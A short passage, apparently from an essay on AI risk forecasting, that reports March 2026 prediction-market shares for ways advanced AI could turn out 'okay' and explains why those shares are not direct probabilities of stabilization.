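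Yudkowsky's prediction market covers the widest range of outcomes. Traders bet on why the outcome would be "okay", meaning that existing people come to no awful harm and the future achieves at least 20% of its possible value. In March 2026 they gave 15% to the option that alignment proves easier than Yudkowsky expects and the leading coalition's efforts work within its lead time, and 7% to worldwide coordination to prevent powerful AGI. None of the main options describes a leader who stops everyone else.

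These percentages are shares of the okay outcomes, so the chance of each option also depends on how likely an okay outcome is. If an okay outcome is 50% likely, the 15% option has a 7.5% chance. That 7.5% is still not an estimate for stabilization, because a coalition could align its own AI in time without preventing anyone else from building a dangerous one later.
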